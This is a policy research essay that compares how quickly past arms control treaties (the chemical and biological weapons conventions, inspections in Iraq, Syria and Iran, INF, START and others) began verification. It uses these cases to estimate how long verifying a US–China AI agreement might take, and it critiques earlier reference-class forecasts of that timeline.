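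The first inspections went ahead despite gaps in the rulebook. The parties approved the equipment list at their first conference, in May 1997, within weeks of entry into force. Other questions took much longer to settle, and the parties did not complete the guidelines on mixtures containing low concentrations of controlled chemicals until 2009.

This was easier to tolerate because the technology changed slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection procedures of 1997 largely still work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If negotiators argued over an AI threshold for twelve years, the systems it was meant to cover could be obsolete before they agreed.

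National consent also remained a problem after the convention took effect. The United States ratified it four days before that date, but Congress passed the necessary domestic law only in October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow.

The first inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention took place 53 months after signature. The preparatory commission spent the first 45 months planning while it waited for 65 ratifications. Most of the recruitment and the inspectors' training took place in the remaining seven or eight months. The United States took about as long to prepare for its first INF inspections, but the chemical inspectorate had the advantage of the earlier planning.

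### VEREX and the Ad Hoc Group

The end of the Cold War gave the parties to the BWC a second chance to add verification. At their 1991 review conference, they asked government experts to assess possible measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. This group, known as VEREX, met four times between March 1992 and September 1993.

VEREX examined 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to taking samples and stationing observers permanently in a plant. It considered what each could detect, what it would cost, and what secrets it might expose. The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that combinations could help. If a state declares a vaccine plant, for example, inspectors can visit to check whether the equipment and staff fit its stated purpose.

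That took 18 months, but VEREX was a study of possible methods. It did not produce tested procedures, so its length understates design time.

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding agreement, and it began work in January 1995. Delegations put brackets around any words they had not all accepted. The disputes in the March 1997 draft had little to do with microbiology. Delegations had bracketed the requirement for a state to make an initial declaration, the 60-day deadline for making it, and the word "verification" (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

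By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft protocol of about 210 pages that replaced the disputed passages with his own compromises. It required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit randomly selected declared sites and could investigate a suspected violation if its executive council agreed.

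### The American rejection and the replies

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not make violators easier to catch and would do little to deter them. He also argued that visits could reveal how the United States defended itself against biological attack and expose companies' confidential information, and he feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues mention only the objection about confidential company information, but the objection about detection was at least as important.

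Supporters replied that the protocol's purpose was to make cheating harder and riskier, and that no regime could detect every secret laboratory. A programme on the Soviet scale would have had to falsify many declarations and keep them consistent. The draft also let hosts use managed access, as the chemical industry already did under the CWC. Some added that the American negotiators who now complained that the protocol was weak had helped to limit its declarations and visits.

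The replies are more convincing on confidentiality than on detection. Several governments had run trial visits at biological plants and reported that inspectors could do useful work without seeing trade secrets. But a small programme in an undeclared building could well have gone undetected under the protocol, as VEREX's findings imply. Whether that risk justified rejecting the protocol depends on the alternative, and the United States offered no other binding verification agreement. The BWC was left without inspections.

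Several governments besides the United States disliked parts of Tóth's compromise, and nobody tried to complete the protocol without Washington. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The group never met again, but its mandate still exists, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) contains a clause preserving that mandate.

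### The working group's last week

The parties did not return to verification in a negotiating body for 21 years, until they set up a working group on strengthening the convention in December 2022. The group could consider "possible legally-binding measures", according to the first report of the BWC Working Group (2023). Verification is one of its seven subjects, which also include scientific cooperation and assistance after an attack (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026).

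The group had hoped to finish in December 2025, but by the end of that session it had only reached page 21 of a 29-page draft (CBW Events, 2025). *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of daily reports, describes faster progress in August 2026. By the end of that month, delegations had formally or informally agreed 93.5% of the text, including nearly all the sub-paragraphs on what future verification talks might cover.

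That figure exaggerates how close the BWC is to having verification. The report's passage on verification proposes another working group, open to all parties. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's suggested agenda covers prohibited activities, agents and toxins and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The United States has raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the report in recent sessions, and the chairman has set aside a dispute over when future bodies would need consensus. Every agreed paragraph is provisional until the delegations accept the whole report.

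The working group on the Biological Weapons Convention has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its report would then go to the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, said in August that he remained optimistic, but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events, in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), doubts that many states would spend another four years on the process if the group fails to agree. Even an agreement in December would produce only a mandate to discuss verification, 54 years after the convention opened for signature.

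### Technique, consent and the order of signing

The table shows how differently the two treaties ordered the same steps.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main multilateral talks on verification | 1980–1992 | 1995–2001 |
| Practical trials or expert study | Trial inspections from 1988 | VEREX, 1992–1993 |
| Verification text | Agreed in September 1992 | Draft rejected by the United States in July 2001 |
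| Opened for signature | January 1993 | April 1972 |
| Entry into force | April 1997 | March 1975 |
| First inspections | June 1997 | None |

Technical work on chemical verification lasted years, but much of it overlapped with political delays that would have held up the treaty anyway. In more than half a century, the parties to the biological convention spent 18 months on a technical study and more than six years negotiating a protocol. Most of the remaining time passed without any serious attempt to design a verification regime.

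Technical difficulty mattered as well as consent. Chemical weapons are easier to verify than biological ones, since an army needs them by the tonne and their production leaves lasting traces. The weaker the verification method, the less a government gains in return for opening its laboratories. A reliable way to detect a small biological weapons programme might have won over some of the protocol's opponents, though probably not those who objected to inspectors on principle.

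A reluctant government has more to lose by rejecting verification when it is part of the original treaty than when it is added later. A state that wanted the benefits of the CWC had to accept inspections, and states outside it faced restrictions on trade in some chemicals. By 2001 the United States had been a party to the BWC for 26 years, and like every other party, it could reject the verification protocol and keep the ban.

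The NPT also left its detailed inspection rules for later, but it required states to accept safeguards and set deadlines for concluding the safeguards agreements. The BWC has no such requirement, so in 2001 the protocol's supporters could not point to a deadline or an existing obligation.

The negotiators of 1971 may still have made a reasonable choice. If they had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused, and there might have been no ban. CBW Events credits the convention with helping to prevent the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. But the ban did not stop the Soviet programme, and other governments had no right to inspect the laboratories where it was growing.

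## Inspections that began within weeks: Iraq, Syria and Iran

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates took years to build, but they could then start work in a new crisis within weeks. IAEA inspectors reached Iraq 41 days after the UN Security Council ordered inspections in April 1991. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus in 2013, 17 days after the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to disarm Syria. The IAEA began verifying an interim nuclear deal with Iran 57 days after negotiators concluded it. But in Iraq and Syria, inspectors needed much longer to find what the government was hiding.

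### Iraq: one resolution, four kinds of inspection

Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq accepted three days later. The IAEA took on the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. The dates below come from the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* and the United Nations.

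| Weapons | Inspectorate | First inspection in 1991 | Days after the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | IAEA | 14 May | 41 |
| Chemical | UNSCOM | 9 June | 67 |
| Missiles | UNSCOM | 30 June | 88 |
| Biological | UNSCOM | By 2 August | 121 at most |

All these inspectors had the same powers over the same defeated country, so the differences probably reflect how well prepared they were. The IAEA began on 15 April with a team of six. Within a month it had assembled 35 people, some from its own safeguards staff and others lent by governments, including experts on uranium enrichment and unexploded bombs. Thorne (1992) explains in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the agency's inspectors had worked together before, while the chemical and missile teams needed longer to train and organise. Thorne led one of the nuclear inspections and was praising his own organisation, but the dates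 support his account. An established inspectorate seems to have saved four to seven weeks.

That advantage is smaller than it may seem. UNSCOM did not exist when the Security Council adopted the resolution, yet it had chemical inspectors in Iraq within ten weeks. It could borrow experts from governments, several of which had been running trial inspections for the chemical weapons treaty since 1988. Iraq was also in no position to bargain. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, the resolution invoked the part of the UN Charter that authorises force, and inspectors had unrestricted authority to enter any Iraqi site.

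The first nuclear team found most of the uranium fuel that the IAEA already knew about, which Iraq had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. The team could not establish what else Iraq had been doing. Someone had stripped the wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear centre, and scattered debris over the traces. At another site, Tarmiya, the electricity supply was far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed to have there.

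Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. When a second team tracked the discs to a military camp in late June, guards refused to let it in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. On 7 July, 95 days after the resolution, Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. In September a sixth team seized documents on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a Baghdad car park for several days.

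The inspectors exposed the main nuclear deception in about three months and found written proof of weapons work in under six. They used photographs from national intelligence services. Tips from these services are still one of the main ways nuclear inspectors learn of secret sites, according to Baker.

### Why long-term monitoring took until 1994

UNSCOM and the IAEA also had to design a permanent system to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons. The Security Council approved their plans on 11 October 1991. According to UNSCOM, Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until 26 November 1993. UNSCOM declared its system "provisionally operational" on 7 October 1994, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1994).

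That was 42 months after Resolution 687. The plans took about six months to write and approve, Iraq's refusal accounted for more than 25, and construction took a little over ten. But ten months understates the work, because UNSCOM had prepared a good deal while waiting and had already carried out 44 inspections in Iraq.

Much of the difficulty came from equipment that could make either permitted goods or weapons. UNSCOM had to find it, tag it and decide how to monitor it, often in industries whose plants its staff had never visited. In several fields neither UNSCOM nor the governments supporting it had the right experts, so UNSCOM recruited specialists from private companies. It also had to develop new inspection methods and adapt sensors to the sites.

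Missile monitoring progressed fastest. By October 1994, inspectors had tagged more than 1,300 missiles, installed over 50 cameras, and written monitoring rules for about 30 sites. Chemical monitoring was less advanced, with four air samplers in place and another 20 planned. For biological monitoring, inspectors were still tagging equipment, and even interim monitoring began only in December, according to a later United Nations report (1994).

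Monitoring was operating in all these areas by June 1995, but Iraq was still hiding its biological weapons programme. UNSCOM's experts had concluded that the programme was large, despite Iraq's denials. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons. In August General Hussein Kamel Hassan, who had run many of the banned programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records.

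This was four years after the first biological inspection. Cameras and tags could show whether Iraq misused equipment UNSCOM knew about, but UNSCOM had to learn what Iraq had made in the past before it could be confident it was monitoring the right things.

Concealment also made it hard for Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, so inspectors could not confirm the quantities. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of the banned weapons. Inspectors who cannot confirm a declaration may be unable to clear a government that has disarmed, as well as miss weapons that still exist.

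### Syria: 17 days to the first inspectors

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened airstrikes. Russia, Syria's ally, worked out a disarmament framework with the United States, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention to avoid the strikes. The table's count starts on the day the two powers agreed on the framework, which was also the day Syria formally joined the convention.

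| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on the framework | 0 |
| 19 September | Syria discloses its weapons and sites | 5 |
| 27 September | The OPCW and the UN Security Council approve the plan | 13 |
| 1 October | Inspectors arrive in Damascus | 17 |
| 6 October | Destruction of production equipment begins | 22 |
| 14 October | The convention enters into force for Syria | 30 |
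| 1 November | Deadline for destroying the production equipment | 48 |
| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria | 282 |

Syria agreed to apply the convention provisionally, which let inspectors start two weeks before it became binding. The 27 September decision, in OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave inspectors the right to inspect "any and all sites" in Syria. It also allowed the organisation to rehire inspectors whose terms had recently expired. The OPCW had been inspecting sites for 16 years by then, so it needed to find experienced people rather than train new ones.

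The first group had 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff, according to a joint OPCW and UN news release (OPCW, 2013). Its most urgent work was technically simple, because Syrian workers could disable the production equipment with cutting torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched. The mission met the 1 November deadline. It had inspected 21 of the 23 declared sites, iWitness News (2013) reported, and did not visit the others because it considered them too dangerous during the civil war.

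In June 2014 the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Statement on the complete removal of declared chemical weapons materials* (2014) announced that 100% of the declared material had left Syria or been destroyed. The figure covered only what Syria had declared, and from 2014 onwards the OPCW could not confirm that the declaration was complete. It later found that Syrian forces had repeatedly used chemical weapons.

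The inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to the Associated Press (*Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). UN News' *Syria* reports that the new government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In November the OPCW's director-general praised its cooperation in destroying the old weapons, according to the state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

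The OPCW had the legal right to visit undeclared sites before its first inspector arrived in Syria, but it found these weapons only after more than twelve years and a change of government. The same right in an AI agreement would be of limited use against a government that lied about its sites and controlled the roads to them.

### Iran: an interim deal that bought time

The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's declared nuclear sites for decades when Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) reached an interim deal in Geneva. IAEA inspectors were already visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow regularly and had cameras and seals in place there.

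| Date | Event | Time since the interim deal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2013 | Interim deal concluded | 0 |
| 12 January 2014 | Parties announce how they will carry it out | 49 days |
| 20 January 2014 | IAEA verifies Iran's first steps | 57 days |
| 18 February 2014 | Talks on a full agreement begin | 86 days |
| 2 April 2015 | Outline of the full agreement | 16 months |
| 14 July 2015 | Full agreement, the JCPOA, concluded | Almost 20 months |
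| 16 January 2016 | JCPOA implemented | Almost 26 months |

Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, began eliminating its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, and halted the main work on a reactor at Arak. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and Fordow. In return, Iran received limited sanctions relief. Technical experts needed about five weeks, from early December to mid-January, to settle how to implement the deal. The IAEA was already measuring enrichment in the same buildings, so the experts did not have to invent a way to do it.

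The interim deal was meant to last six months, and the parties hoped to finish a full agreement within a year. They missed that target by almost eight months and extended the interim deal several times. Without the interim deal, Iran could have spent the extra time installing centrifuges and accumulating enriched uranium, and the other governments would have had good reason to abandon the talks. The main sanctions on oil and banking stayed in place, so Iran still had a strong reason to conclude the full agreement, although critics, including the Israeli government, reasonably feared that early sanctions relief would weaken the pressure.

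The talks on the JCPOA (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) lasted nearly 17 months. Verification was only part of them, because the negotiators also argued over how many centrifuges Iran could keep and when sanctions would end. In February 2015 Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, joined the talks and worked on the technical questions. The parties reached agreement five months later. Negotiating detailed verification after the interim deal therefore probably took between five and 17 months. Even the higher figure excludes the secret American and Iranian talks in Oman earlier in 2013 and a decade of argument over inspections before that.

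The resulting regime was much better suited to finding a secret plant than the interim one. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its uranium from the mine onwards and its production of centrifuge parts. Iran would have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuge parts to build a secret enrichment plant. If Iran disputed inspectors' request to visit an undeclared site, it had at most 24 days before it had to comply or risk the return of sanctions.

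The limits on Iran's programme also gave inspectors more time to detect a violation. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb under the JCPOA, compared with two or three months before it.

The JCPOA took effect six months and two days after its conclusion, just over the six months Guest had forecast. In that time Iran had to remove thousands of centrifuges, ship most of its enriched uranium to Russia and disable the core of the Arak reactor, and the IAEA had to confirm each step. Little of the delay was due to unfinished verification rules. As Guest assumed, the negotiators had settled most of the verification details before concluding the deal, although they needed an interim deal to give them time.

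The new inspection regime did not reveal everything either. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents, and Israel later publicised a warehouse near Tehran. IAEA inspectors sampled the warehouse in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. The material probably came from work done years before the JCPOA. The United States had left the agreement by then, and from 2019 Iran gradually stopped observing its limits.

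### Whether equal powers could start as quickly

The three countries differed in several ways that affected how soon inspectors could start.

| Condition | Iraq, 1991 | Syria, 2013 | Iran, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Established for nuclear work, new for the rest | Established | Established |
| Methods and instruments | Tested for nuclear material, weakest for biology | Tested | Tested |
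| Outside pressure | Defeat, sanctions and the threat of force | Threat of airstrikes | Sanctions |
| Checks already in place | Twice-yearly visits to declared nuclear sites | None | Regular inspections, cameras and seals |
| Who was inspected | One state | One state | One state |

An AI agreement between the United States and China would start with almost none of these advantages. No international body inspects data centres, and nobody has tested an inspection method that both governments accept. The Security Council could not order inspections as it did in Iraq, because either country could veto the resolution.

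The last row may show the most important difference. The governments that wrote the rules for Iraq, Syria and Iran could demand very wide access because they were not opening their own sites under those rules. The United States and China would each have to grant the other whatever access it demanded for itself. The INF Treaty worked that way, and even its simple inspections did not start until seven months after signature.

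Fear of a catastrophe might replace outside pressure, as Guest expected. If both governments were frightened enough, they could probably send officials to a few of each other's declared data centres within weeks. UNSCOM put together its first chemical team in under ten weeks. The officials could count racks of chips and check them against a list, but they would still need a tested way to tell what the chips had been computing.

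The biological inspections in Iraq are the closest match for that problem. Inspectors had no established method for judging equipment with many legitimate uses, and they started both inspections and monitoring later for biological weapons than in the other three fields. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since AI chips do not multiply like bacteria and a large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter. But UNSCOM had powers that neither the United States nor China is likely to grant the other.

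Iran's interim deal is the easiest of these precedents for equal powers to adapt, because it required Iran to stop only a few activities while the parties negotiated the rest. It worked because the IAEA could verify the freeze with equipment it already had. The United States and China would need to choose a first limit they could already check, such as a halt to building very large data centres, which are visible in satellite images. A freeze on training new models would be closer to what they wanted, but they would have to trust each other to comply until the means to verify it were built.

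## Choosing the comparison group and correcting it

The time needed to set up verification has varied widely between arms control treaties. Inspectors reached Soviet missile bases seven months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, but 30 years after governments signed the nuclear test ban, nobody can yet request an on-site inspection under it. Reference-class forecasting turns such a record into an estimate. The forecaster picks a group of similar past cases, finds out how long they usually took, and only then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. People who start from the details of their own plan tend to leave out the kinds of delays that held up similar plans.

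Guest used this method, which he took partly from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Its weakness is that the forecaster chooses both the comparison group and the start and end dates, and either choice can change the answer by years.

### Eleven agreements side by side

The table gives commonly cited dates for the agreements described so far. It leaves out Iraq and Syria, where outside powers largely set the terms. It includes SALT I, which froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers and had no inspections. The parties did not sign the Iran deal (JCPOA) as a treaty, so the signature column gives the date they concluded it.

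| Agreement | Technical work begins | Talks begin | Signature | Entry into force | First inspections | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT safeguards | By 1961 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | Early 1972 | Dec 1977 |
| SALT I | 1950s | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | None planned | At signature |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1992 | 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | None | None |
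| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Late 1950s | Spring 1974 | Jul 1974 | Dec 1990 | Permitted from Dec 1990 | Dec 1990 |
| INF | By 1983 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | Jul 1988 | Mar 1990 |
| CFE | Unclear | Mar 1989 | Nov 1990 | Jul 1992 (provisional) | Jul 1992 | Nov 1992 |
| START I | 1980s | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | Mar 1995 | Mid-1995 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1970s | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 | 2000 |
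| Comprehensive test ban (CTBT) | 1976 | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| New START | Inherited | Spring 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Apr 2011 | Apr 2011 |
| JCPOA | Inherited | Feb 2014 | Jul 2015 | Jan 2016 | Jan 2016 | Jan 2016 |

The dates for full operation are partly a matter of judgement. The INF date is when the X-ray machine at Votkinsk started working, and the chemical convention date is when inspections of American commercial plants began. For the NPT, the table uses the month Japan's safeguards agreement took effect, since by then the system covered the main industrial states.

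The dates for technical work are even rougher, because research rarely has an official start date. They are consistent with the 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts in *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025). According to those interviews, in most cases people had worked on definitions or feasible verification methods for years, and sometimes decades, before formal talks began. The interviews support this general pattern but do not provide a number of years that a forecaster could use.

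### How the dates change the median

Seven of these regimes have carried out inspections: NPT safeguards, INF, CFE, START I, the chemical convention, New START and the JCPOA. The next table gives their median, the middle value when the cases are ordered by length. The right-hand column adds the two nuclear test treaties. The threshold treaty counts as complete from the date its on-site rights took effect, and the CTBT counts as unfinished. The median can include an unfinished case without an estimate of its final length, as long as that case has already lasted longer than the median.

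| Interval | Median of seven regimes | Median with the two test treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks to signature | 35 months | 32 months |
| Start of talks to first inspections | 78 months | 80 months |
| Signature to first inspections | 20 months | 43 months |
| Entry into force to first inspections | 1 month | Cannot include the CTBT |
| Signature to full operation | 27 months | 47 months |

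In the same seven regimes, inspections usually started a month after the treaty took effect and six and a half years after talks began. The one-month figure is of little use for predicting how long preparation takes, because governments usually prepare before a treaty takes effect, and some treaties schedule the first inspections for a set time after that date.

The interval from signature to first inspections most closely matches Guest's assumption that little remains to be done after signature, and it also changes most with the choice of cases. Its median more than doubles when the two test treaties are included, and adding the biological convention as well hardly changes it. Adding SALT I to the original seven, with a delay of zero because the satellites were already in orbit, lowers the median to 16 months. Leaving out START I and CFE, on the grounds that the Soviet breakup delayed them,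 lowers it to 12.

Seven cases are also very few. If they were independent draws from a large population of similar agreements, the true median would lie between the second-shortest and second-longest delays, about 7 and 43 months, with a probability of 87.5%. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent. Governments signed INF, CFE, START I and the chemical convention within little more than five years, as the Cold War was ending.

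### What Guest's 4.5 years measures

Guest estimated how long an AI agreement would take to negotiate by averaging five groups of past agreements, weighting each group by how relevant he thought it was.

| Group | Weight | Mean, years | Weight × mean | Interval measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of talks to signature |
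| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of talks to signature |
| Safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the NPT to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |

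The products add up to 4.54 years, which Guest rounded to 4.5. He then lowered this to about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened governments to negotiate faster.

The five groups measure three different intervals. Safeguards agreements have 20% of the weight but contribute over 40% of the total. Their interval starts after a country has joined the main treaty and ends when its inspection agreement takes legal effect. That interval covers much of the work of setting up verification. Guest wrote that he had not looked for any reference classes for this work, but his table included one, which he treated as evidence about negotiating time.

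Without the safeguards group, the remaining weights add up to 80%:

(0.34 + 0.78 + 0.58 + 0.96) / 0.80 = 3.3 years

That is a better estimate of the time to signature. But the 9.4 years should not be used as the estimate for verification without correction, because a few extreme cases can dominate a mean. The eight entries in the earlier table of safeguards agreements, counting the five western European states once, have a mean of almost five years and a median of two. Timor-Leste's 21 years account for most of the difference. Guest left out low-income countries, which removes cases like Timor-Leste, but a rich country with no nuclear industry also has little reason to hurry.

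The groups also overlap. SALT I is in both of the first two, and the great-power security agreements are a subset of the multilateral ones. Guest pointed out that the overlap makes the data look less varied than they are, and he tried to use his judgement to adjust for it.

He gives half of the weight to data from Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011), which studied the negotiation of 168 agreements on many subjects. Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) introduced an earlier version of the data, which covers 170 agreements and records how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli found that security talks took longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, while talks on other subjects took less time.

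Simonelli measures the time from the first written proposal to signature. This includes some of the preliminary period that Guest's nuclear groups leave out, but excludes the time spent on ratification, recruiting inspectors or testing equipment. The data also exclude bilateral treaties such as INF and New START. The averages of 2.9 and 3.2 years describe how long governments take to agree on a text, and many of those texts may have needed no inspectors.

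### Founding an organisation and starting inspections

In response to Guest's forecast, Yadav at the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to fill in the missing step. Yadav estimated that fully implementing AI oversight could take 6 to 12 months, and that industry cooperation and preparation might shorten the time to proper enforcement to between one and three months. The estimate is part of a larger forecast, which gave at least a 40% chance that there would be time to implement an agreement while it could still help.

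Yadav relied mostly on how quickly governments had founded verification bodies. They set up the CTBT's preparatory commission in the year they signed the treaty. They did the same with the consultative commission of the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The chemical weapons inspectorate started work soon after its convention took effect. Yadav acknowledged that a new body would not be ready at once, and estimated about six months to the first audit, "based on intuition".

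These precedents look slower if we follow each body to its first use.

| Body | First meeting or founding | First use of the checks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory commission for the chemical convention | February 1993 | First inspections, June 1997 | 52 months |
| CTBT preparatory commission | November 1996 | First certified stations, 2000 | About 4 years |
| Open Skies Consultative Commission | 1992 | First flights under the treaty in force, 2002 | About 10 years |

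Much of each delay was political. Open Skies received its last required ratifications only in November 2001 and entered into force in January 2002, though its members flew practice missions before then. But even the chemical inspectorate, which had planned for nearly four years, needed another seven or eight months for most of its hiring and training.

The estimate is more accurate if the count starts at entry into force. New START, START I, CFE and the JCPOA were all fully working within a year of taking effect, as Yadav would have expected. INF took 21 months, because of the X-ray machine, and the chemical convention took about three years. Six to twelve months is reasonable for a regime whose methods, staff and rules are nearly ready when the agreement becomes binding, but would be optimistic for one that still had to invent a measuring device.

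### The trade-off between transparency and security

Some agreements need no preparation after signature because each side can already see what it needs to, while others are never signed because the necessary inspections would reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains both results with a model in which one state might arm secretly and another tries to find out.

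The monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. Ignoring the discount that the model applies to future gains, this requires:

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ (λG − k) / S

The left side is the chance that the other state finds out. λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, after which everyone can see it, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. On the right, G is what a successful cheater gains compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and S is the total value the agreement creates for the two sides.

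With made-up values of λ = 10%, G = 12, k = 0.1 and S = 3, monitors need to catch about 30% of attempts. If secret arming succeeds twice as quickly, so that λ is 20%, they need to catch about 71%. Monitoring that works for a slow technology can therefore fail for a faster one, even if the inspectors are just as skilled.

There is also an upper limit on access, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating does not exceed what the inspected state can safely allow.

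The treaties between the two world wars fit this account well. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies and newspapers could watch. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or land forces. A factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so checks would have had to be intrusive, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were.

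Satellites later made missile silos visible to rival states, as open shipyards had made battleships visible. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing the superpowers' nuclear forces failed in 1964 and SALT I succeeded in 1972 because satellite surveillance had improved in between. But the Soviet Union had also built far more missiles by 1972, which probably made a freeze more attractive to it, so better satellites may not be the whole explanation.

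In the INF talks, negotiators spent part of the design time finding a check that satisfied both limits. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the later talks it proposed access to a single missile factory, with the low-resolution X-ray check described earlier. A longer negotiating period will not help if no check can satisfy both limits.

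A sceptic could reply that governments like to blame spying for refusals that have other causes. Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real strength. The model may give domestic politics too small a role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book looks at how leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible.

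### What lengthens or shortens the work

Having the technology ready appears to save the most time. The verification methods for SALT I, New START and the JCPOA were all in use before the parties concluded those agreements, and verification began zero to twelve months later. Most of the INF regime needed only simple tools and began after seven months. The regime's X-ray machine took 27 months, and equipment for detecting radioactive xenon took years.

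Having an existing organisation shortens setup less than one might expect. In Iraq, it saved the nuclear inspectors four to seven weeks, and the United States needed only seven months to build its INF inspection agency from nothing. The IAEA had existed for over a decade when the NPT opened for signature, yet inspections under the treaty did not begin for another 43 months because governments had not written the rules.

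An agreement between two governments may not even need an international organisation, since the parties to bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other. International bodies do, however, carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspection arrangements in a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. That count comes from *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, one of several teams of researchers that analysed the database over two days in April 2026. Two governments could therefore start routine visits without founding an agency, but they would have little precedent for investigating each other's suspicious sites without one.

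Treaties with more parties usually take longer to reach their first inspections. The median time from signature is 12 months for the three treaties between Washington and Moscow, and 43 months for CFE, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. This evidence applies only to the negotiations, because trade deals don't need weapons inspectors.

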